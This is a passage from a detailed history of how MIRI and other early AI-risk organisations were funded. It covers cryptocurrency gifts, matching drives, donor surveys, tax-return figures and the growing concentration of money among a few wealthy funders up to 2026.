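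The price of XRP rose sharply soon after the gift. By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for roughly $227,000, about 73 per cent more than the $131,250 that a quarter of the gift was worth when MIRI received it.

MIRI could not count on getting as good a price for the rest. To reach $525,000, it needed another $298,000 from the remaining three-quarters, or about 76 per cent of their original value. Muehlhauser thought it "quite plausible" that MIRI would eventually get that much or more, and XRP was still trading above its price on the day of the gift.

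The later sales seem to have gone less well. MIRI's accounts for 2014 show that it sold securities for $871,600, which was $129,329 less than their book value. Its holding of "other securities", which probably included the XRP, fell from $512,105 to $13,996. If the entire loss came from XRP, McCaleb's gift brought in roughly $400,000, but some of the loss may have come from other investments.

MIRI had planned from the start to reduce its risk. It converted some of the XRP into dollars and bitcoin and kept a significant amount as an investment. MIRI explained that it held more XRP than made sense for a diversified portfolio, and it offered to sell some directly to its supporters, which would also bring new users to Ripple. This arrangement was better for MIRI than for the buyers, who already gave it money and would now take on part of its risk.

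### Thiel's three-to-one match

In MIRI's winter 2013 fundraising drive, Thiel offered to give $3 for every dollar from new large donors. In its review of the year, MIRI used that term for people who gave $5,000 in a year after giving less than $5,000 in total before. MIRI counted employer matching funds as part of their giving.

If the drive used the same definition, somebody who gave $5,000 would have brought MIRI another $15,000 from Thiel. At that rate, $83,333 from new large donors, or about seventeen gifts of $5,000, would have brought in all of the $250,000 that MIRI lists from him that year.

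Unlike the three-to-one match that Karlan and List had tested, Thiel's offer rewarded people for giving at least a certain amount. Somebody who had planned to give $3,000 had a strong reason to add another $2,000. New donors who gave this much might also give again after the match ended, which would make MIRI less dependent on Thiel.

In January 2014, MIRI described the drive as successful and planned its hiring around the proceeds. It then set a fundraising target of $1.7 million for the year beginning in March 2014, slightly more than it had raised with McCaleb's help. Muehlhauser called this a "stretch" goal that MIRI might well miss, and intended to spend more of his own time on fundraising.

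### What the larger donors told MIRI

MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, why they had given that year and how they liked to stay in touch. About 35 people answered.

Twenty-one of the larger donors who replied had found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on Less Wrong or Overcoming Bias, the blog where he wrote before it. Another four came through his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. His writing had therefore brought in about 70 per cent of the larger donors who replied.

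The remaining ten or so came from all other sources, so the Summit cannot have introduced many of these donors to MIRI. This supports the decision to sell it. But the survey counted donors regardless of how much they gave, and the few who gave the most may have had different interests. Thiel and Edwin Evans, for example, had arrived through an interest in the singularity, and CoinDesk reported that McCaleb shared this interest.

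Nearly all respondents gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important. About half also mentioned being excited about its new focus on technical research and the results so far. This is good evidence that the new focus pleased many of the donors who stayed, but MIRI asked only people who gave in 2013, so the answers don't show how many others it had put off.

MIRI concluded that it was still very hard to win donors who had not already spent time with ideas about rationality, effective altruism or the risks from advanced AI. It decided to keep looking for donors in those communities, and would usually introduce people from outside to them before asking for money. Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion in 2012.

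### The accounts for 2012 and 2013

The changes of these two years are easy to see in the tax returns, as ProPublica reproduces them:

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Programme income | $295,086 | $1,203 |
| Sales of assets | $332,324 | $365,806 |
| Investment and other income | $481 | $25,955 |
| Total revenue | $1,633,946 | $1,722,383 |
| Spending | $1,314,099 | $702,093 |
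| Officers' pay | $239,592 | $221,132 |
| Other salaries | $188,729 | $80,257 |
| Surplus | $319,847 | $1,020,290 |
| Net assets at year end | $752,290 | $1,778,189 |

Without income from asset sales, the institute would have ended 2012 with a deficit of about $12,500. That income was most likely the first payment for the Summit, since there are no reports of the institute selling anything else of comparable value.

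XRP cannot explain all of the $365,806 that MIRI gained from asset sales in 2013. MIRI had sold only $227,000 worth by March 2014, and even if all of that was profit made in 2013, almost $139,000 would remain. The rest most likely came from a second payment for the Summit. Smaller gains may have come from bitcoin, which MIRI also accepted and which rose steeply that year.

McCaleb's gift probably appears under contributions for 2013. MIRI held $512,105 in "other securities" at the end of that year, close to the value of the gift, and it reported only one non-cash donation in 2014, worth $104,822. If the return valued the XRP at $525,000, all other contributions came to about $804,000, a fifth less than in 2012. Much of that drop may be due to timing. On the accrual basis that MIRI adopted later, contributions were $1,057,440 in 2012 and $1,617,844 in 2013, and the total without McCaleb's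 gift rose by about 3 per cent.

MIRI's spending fell by 47 per cent in 2013, mainly because it no longer had to pay for a conference or for CFAR's work. It spent 41 cents of every dollar it took in. The new research team still cost very little, since MIRI paid just $80,257 to staff who were not officers. By the spring of 2014 MIRI had three full-time Friendly AI researchers, about 25 former workshop participants who had done well and wanted to return, and about 40 applicants it considered promising.

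MIRI received the money before it had hired most of the people the money was meant to pay. At the end of 2013 it had enough to cover two and a half years at that year's rate of spending, far more than the one year Reinhart had recommended. About $1,245,000 of its assets were in cash and savings, so it could have kept going for 21 months without selling any XRP.

MIRI also no longer had difficulty with the public support test. Its public share was 58 per cent for 2013, well above the required third, and almost 56 per cent a year later.

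## How dependence on a few donors shaped the work

In the year from March 2013, three men gave more than half of MIRI's donations. Donors like these certainly determined how much work the field did, but cases in which one of them changed its direction are much harder to find. The clearest examples of funding changing what researchers worked on come from Oxford, where institutions provided most of the money.

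### How concentrated the money was

The table shows the estimated share of the institute's contributions that came from its largest donor and from its top three combined, for each period with enough figures.

| Period | Contributions | Largest donor | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2004 | $9,160 | Edwin Evans, 76% | 93% |
| 2007 | $323,000 to $646,000 | Peter Thiel, 19–39% | More than half |
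| 2010 | $756,002 | Thiel, about 33% | About 50% |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | At least 13% | Unknown |
| March 2013–February 2014 | $1,659,000 | Jed McCaleb, 32% | 53% |

Brandon Reinhart found that Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell together gave $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's donations. If "most" means more than half, the total was below $646,000, and Thiel's $125,000 was between 19 and 39 per cent of it.

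The 2010 total comes from ProPublica, and Thiel's $250,000 is the staff's estimate for the year to early 2011. Adding the $125,000 that Jaan Tallinn and Evans pledged that winter gives $375,000, or 49.6 per cent of the 2010 total. Part of that pledge may have arrived in January 2011, and another donor may have given more than Tallinn or Evans did.

The 2012 figure is based on a $130,000 donation from one programmer, though someone else may have given more. The last row comes from MIRI's own list of gifts.

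The years 2006, 2008 and 2009 are missing because there is no separate total for gifts. The 2011 total is known, but not what Thiel or Tallinn gave that year.

The public support test gives a rough upper limit on how much of MIRI's support came from a few donors. In the five years to 2013, 58 per cent of its support counted as public. The other 42 per cent includes everything that large donors gave above a limit of 2 per cent of total support each. Three donors could therefore have given at most 48 per cent over the five years (42 plus three times 2), and one donor at most 44 per cent. Gifts made through other public charities could raise these maximums, because the limit does not normally apply to them.

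The institute depended heavily on its largest donor, but that was not always the same person. Evans, Thiel and McCaleb each held that position at some point, and they had come to the institute in different ways. Funding for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was even more concentrated in 2008–09, when James Martin's school and one anonymous philanthropist supplied about 85 per cent of it.

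### Choosing what to pay for

The simplest way for donors to set priorities is to choose which projects to fund. Brian and Sabine Atkins did this when they funded Eliezer Yudkowsky's fellowship, and in early 2010 donors earmarked about a fifth of a $100,000 fundraising drive for particular proposals.

Donors could also withhold money. Michael Vassar's "Persistent Problems Group" still needed funding in early 2011. Jasen Murray's comments on the interview notes, Karnofsky (2011), describe a group that would have a panel of experts review research, run experiments, and let promising young scientists work there full time without having to teach or apply for grants.

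Most readers who discussed the idea in the comments on Reinhart's review, *SIAI*, were doubtful. One was surprised that the project existed, since it seemed to have little to do with the institute's main purpose. Another asked why the group would do better than the scientists who already write survey papers. The institute does not seem to have launched the project.

If Vassar could not get his own project started even as the charity's president, donors may have had an effective veto. But he left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a company that gave personalised medical advice, so he may have found a better way to pursue a similar idea.

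OpenCog is stronger evidence for the other side. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to start this open-source project to build a general AI, and its director of research, Ben Goertzel, led the work. According to Timelines, the company Novamente donated a large body of code, and Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software, supported 11 interns that year. The project had outside support and matched the institute's plan to build an AI, but the institute lost interest after Tyler Emerson left as executive director in early 2009, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

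Thiel did not cut his funding over this. In the year to early 2011 he gave the institute about twice what he had given in 2007. OpenCog may partly explain why he later remembered the institute as wanting to push AI forward, since for a year or two it did pay for an attempt to build an AI. But he was recalling this more than a decade later, after he had become a critic.

The staff also turned down a way to become less dependent on donors. Karnofsky suggested that they develop harmless products, such as speech recognition or translation software, to bring in profits and prestige. They disagreed because they worried about spreading knowledge of how to build AI, but they accepted his point about academic publications. Donors with far more money than the institute's usual supporters listened to Karnofsky, so the institute had a strong incentive to agree with him on both points.

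FHI had less freedom, because its grants from the European Union and the reinsurer Amlin committed it to subjects that some of its staff would not have chosen. A rich individual who liked the institute's general aim usually asked less of it than a grant committee did.

### Donors on the board

In 2011 the three major donors on the Singularity Institute's board could outvote the two employees on it, so they had the formal power to replace the institute's leaders or reject its plans. That year the institute made Luke Muehlhauser executive director, and over the next two years it sold the Singularity Summit and turned to mathematical research.

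Some donors stayed on the board for many years. The five directors listed on the 2014 return were Yudkowsky, Vassar, Matthew Fallshaw, Kevin Fischer and Evans, the chairman. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute credits Fischer with $21,230 and Evans with $639,196, including matching money. Evans remained chairman until at least 2022 and was still a director in 2024, twenty years after his $7,000 gift. Blake Borgeson, whose total is $510,492, had joined the board by 2019.

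The biggest donors of the period were not on the board of directors. Thiel joined a separate board of advisers in February 2006, which gave him no vote, and neither Tallinn nor McCaleb appears among the directors for 2014. This suggests that large donors did not gain control through board seats.

According to Timelines, later accounts credit Muehlhauser with the institute's recovery and place its turn to research under his leadership. These accounts probably understate the board's role, since a director who approves a plan in a monthly meeting leaves less of a record than the executive who announces it. Still, the board's approval of a plan does not mean that it imposed the plan. The donors on the board may have had the most influence when they chose Muehlhauser, whose priorities then shaped the next few years.

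### Work that attracted donors

Staff may also have chosen their activities with donors in mind, without anyone telling them to. There is good evidence that community building brought in money. Yudkowsky said in 2012 that Less Wrong had worked where his earlier attempts to expand the institute had not, and his writing had attracted most of the larger donors who answered MIRI's survey. The visiting fellows programme had almost paid for itself.

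Raising money was not the original reason for this work, though. In April 2003, years before Less Wrong existed, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he wanted to write about rationality to attract very good programmers. This message is better evidence of his motives than his 2012 comment, because by 2012 he knew how many donors the essays had produced. The institute's page on its achievements in 2009, which Timelines quotes, called Less Wrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many visiting fellows had discovered the institute there.

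The institute also gave up several activities that helped it raise money. It ended the fellows programme in its existing form in March 2011, though the summer camp on rationality that replaced it could attract the same kind of donor. It sold the Summit, its main source of regular income apart from gifts. It helped the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) become independent, knowing that some donors would follow it.

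In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI. An organisation that cared mainly about its income would probably not have made this change.

But the new direction also pleased about half of the donors in the survey. MIRI ran the survey after the change, so staff cannot have been following it, but they had been talking to donors for years and probably knew what many of them wanted. The timing shows that staff were willing to give up reliable income for research, but not that they would have done so if their main supporters had objected.

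### Which projects survived

Donors can shape a field by choosing which groups to fund, even if they never influence what any group works on. If ten groups want to study AI risk in ten different ways and the only willing donors like two of them, the other eight disappear. The two that survive can still truthfully say that they chose their own work.

Conditions in these years suited this kind of selection. Even in 2014 MIRI struggled to win donors from outside the communities it already knew, so a group whose approach did not appeal to those communities would have had few other people to ask. The Cambridge centre shows how much one supporter could matter. Tallinn's gift had already paid to set it up when the European Research Council rejected its application.

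However, the Singularity Institute often shaped its donors' views. Tallinn had learned of Friendly AI from the institute, and most of the donors in the survey had started as Yudkowsky's readers. The institute had persuaded these people, or at least introduced them to the problem, before they funded work on it.

The institute also continued after its main supporters stopped funding it. When the Atkinses withdrew in 2002, Yudkowsky kept working, at some personal sacrifice. Timelines dates the end of Thiel's funding to 2015, but according to ProPublica, contributions rose from $1,584,114 that year to $2,277,661 in 2016. Excluding a $500,000 grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, they still rose by about 12 per cent.

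This is good evidence that MIRI did not depend on the tastes of Thiel or the Atkinses in particular. It is weaker evidence against selection as a whole, since the donors who replaced them already cared about the same problem. Groups that found no donors left no tax returns, and the histories, such as Anders Sandberg's memoir of FHI, come mostly from people whose organisations survived. Selection is therefore the hardest kind of donor influence to rule out, and probably the most important.

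### What went unfunded

Very few donors paid for academic posts. FHI could not afford everyone it wanted to hire in late 2012, and the Cambridge centre was still looking for money to employ its first researcher in 2014. Both had good candidates or plans but not enough money. The Singularity Institute had more direct access to donors, but it spent their money mainly on its own staff and events. MIRI did not begin applying for grants until late 2013, so before then it had made little attempt to find the kind of funder that usually pays for university research.

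A shortage of money less clearly explains the lack of research on machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In the 2011 interview, staff described work on decision theory and on how a program could rewrite itself without changing its goals, but no research on machine learning. The visiting fellows were also thinking about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

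MIRI did later try that subject, announcing a research plan in July 2016 on making advanced machine-learning systems safe. A year later it said it would do relatively little of this work for the time being, because two of the researchers had left and a third was on leave. Three months later it received its largest grant up to then. More money in 2011 might have paid for a different kind of researcher, but MIRI's own interests and its shortage of suitable people seem to have mattered at least as much as funding.

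Policy work was also rare. Carl Shulman wrote a paper in 2009 on arms control and a possible explosion in machine intelligence, and FHI advised government bodies, but nobody gave FHI a large grant for policy. Tallinn's later giving suggests that he did not object to funding policy work on principle. In 2025 he gave $1,635,000 to the AI Policy Institute, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. That is more than MIRI received in total contributions in 2013. He may have changed his mind about policy, or he may have had no such organisation to support in 2011.

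### Institutional money arrives

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded the previous year. The institute used the money for research grants, many to university researchers.

Musk's gift was more than two and a half times what the Singularity Institute and MIRI had received in contributions from 2010 to 2013. In 2013, MIRI spent $702,093 and FHI may have spent about $390,000 on AI, which puts the field's spending at roughly $1.1 million. The gift equaled about nine years of spending at that rate. Even if FHI spent twice as much as estimated, the gift would have covered more than six years.

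The Singularity Summit, one of the older donor-funded activities, may have helped bring this about. According to an account quoted by Timelines, it played "a key causal role" in interesting Tegmark and in the creation of his institute. If so, Reinhart was right to value the contacts people made there, and the donors who thought the conference a distraction missed its largest benefit. But this judgement was made after the new institute had succeeded, and people tend to remember the meetings that had results.

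Open Philanthropy, led by Karnofsky, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. An early AI grant, listed as "Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction", went to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI later, in August 2016, giving $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It published its reasons at length because it and others had found that research hard to assess.

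In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years. According to Timelines, one reason was a very positive review of a MIRI paper by an outside machine-learning researcher. Another was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. The review was closer to what Karnofsky had wanted in 2011, when he asked for achievements that outsiders could recognise.

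Some of the people who made these judgements were insiders. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2017 grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, lists Nick Beckstead as the investigator. Beckstead had debated the case for the Singularity Institute with Karnofsky in 2010 and had since worked at FHI. Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to become a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. The new foundation had a more formal process and much more money, but it drew on people from the same small circle.

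MIRI now credits Open Philanthropy with giving $15,925,143, almost ten times Thiel's total. Individuals also continued to make large gifts. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth $15,592,829, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $4,378,159. If MIRI's return used those values, the two donors supplied 77 per cent of its $25,771,321 in contributions that year, a higher concentration than in 2013, when the top three gave about half.

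### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, have become large. In October 2026 it gave $22,732,096 for general support to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, according to the institute's *Funders* list. Four smaller grants since March 2025 bring Epoch AI's total from this donor to about $34.6 million.

Tallinn has become a funder on a similar scale. He was the only funder of a round expected to distribute $34.92 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The main round of 2026 grew to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of the fund's forecast range, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder.

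The grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share includes about $9 million that the list marks separately, apparently as pledges to match other people's donations. Some of the money goes to other causes, such as longevity research, but Tallinn's part of this one round is still about 340 times the $100,000 he gave MIRI in the year from March 2013.

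Two men therefore paid for the whole round, and one of them is also Coefficient Giving's main donor. The field has far more organisations than in 2013, but many of them still depend on the same few wealthy donors.

The fund tries to limit how much this affects the choice of grants. A changing group of independent assessors (twelve in 2025) recommends the grants and may support work outside the funders' stated priorities. Those priorities still guide the assessors, so the arrangement reduces the donor's influence on individual decisions more than on the general direction. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists diversifying funding sources and making recipients more independent among the aims of the fund's matching pledges. The Singularity Institute used matching for much the same purpose, when small gifts helped it pass the public support test.

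AI companies now also pay for some safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. Tallinn also donated. The companies add money from outside the small group of earlier donors, but they have a commercial interest in what safety researchers conclude.

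The Future of Life Institute has grown well beyond Musk's first gift. In 2024 it took in $21.3 million and spent $17.4 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. MIRI received $595,907 in contributions that year, less than half its 2013 total, and spent $6.5 million. It covered most of the difference from its reserves, and its remaining net assets of $15.2 million would last a little over two years at that rate of spending.
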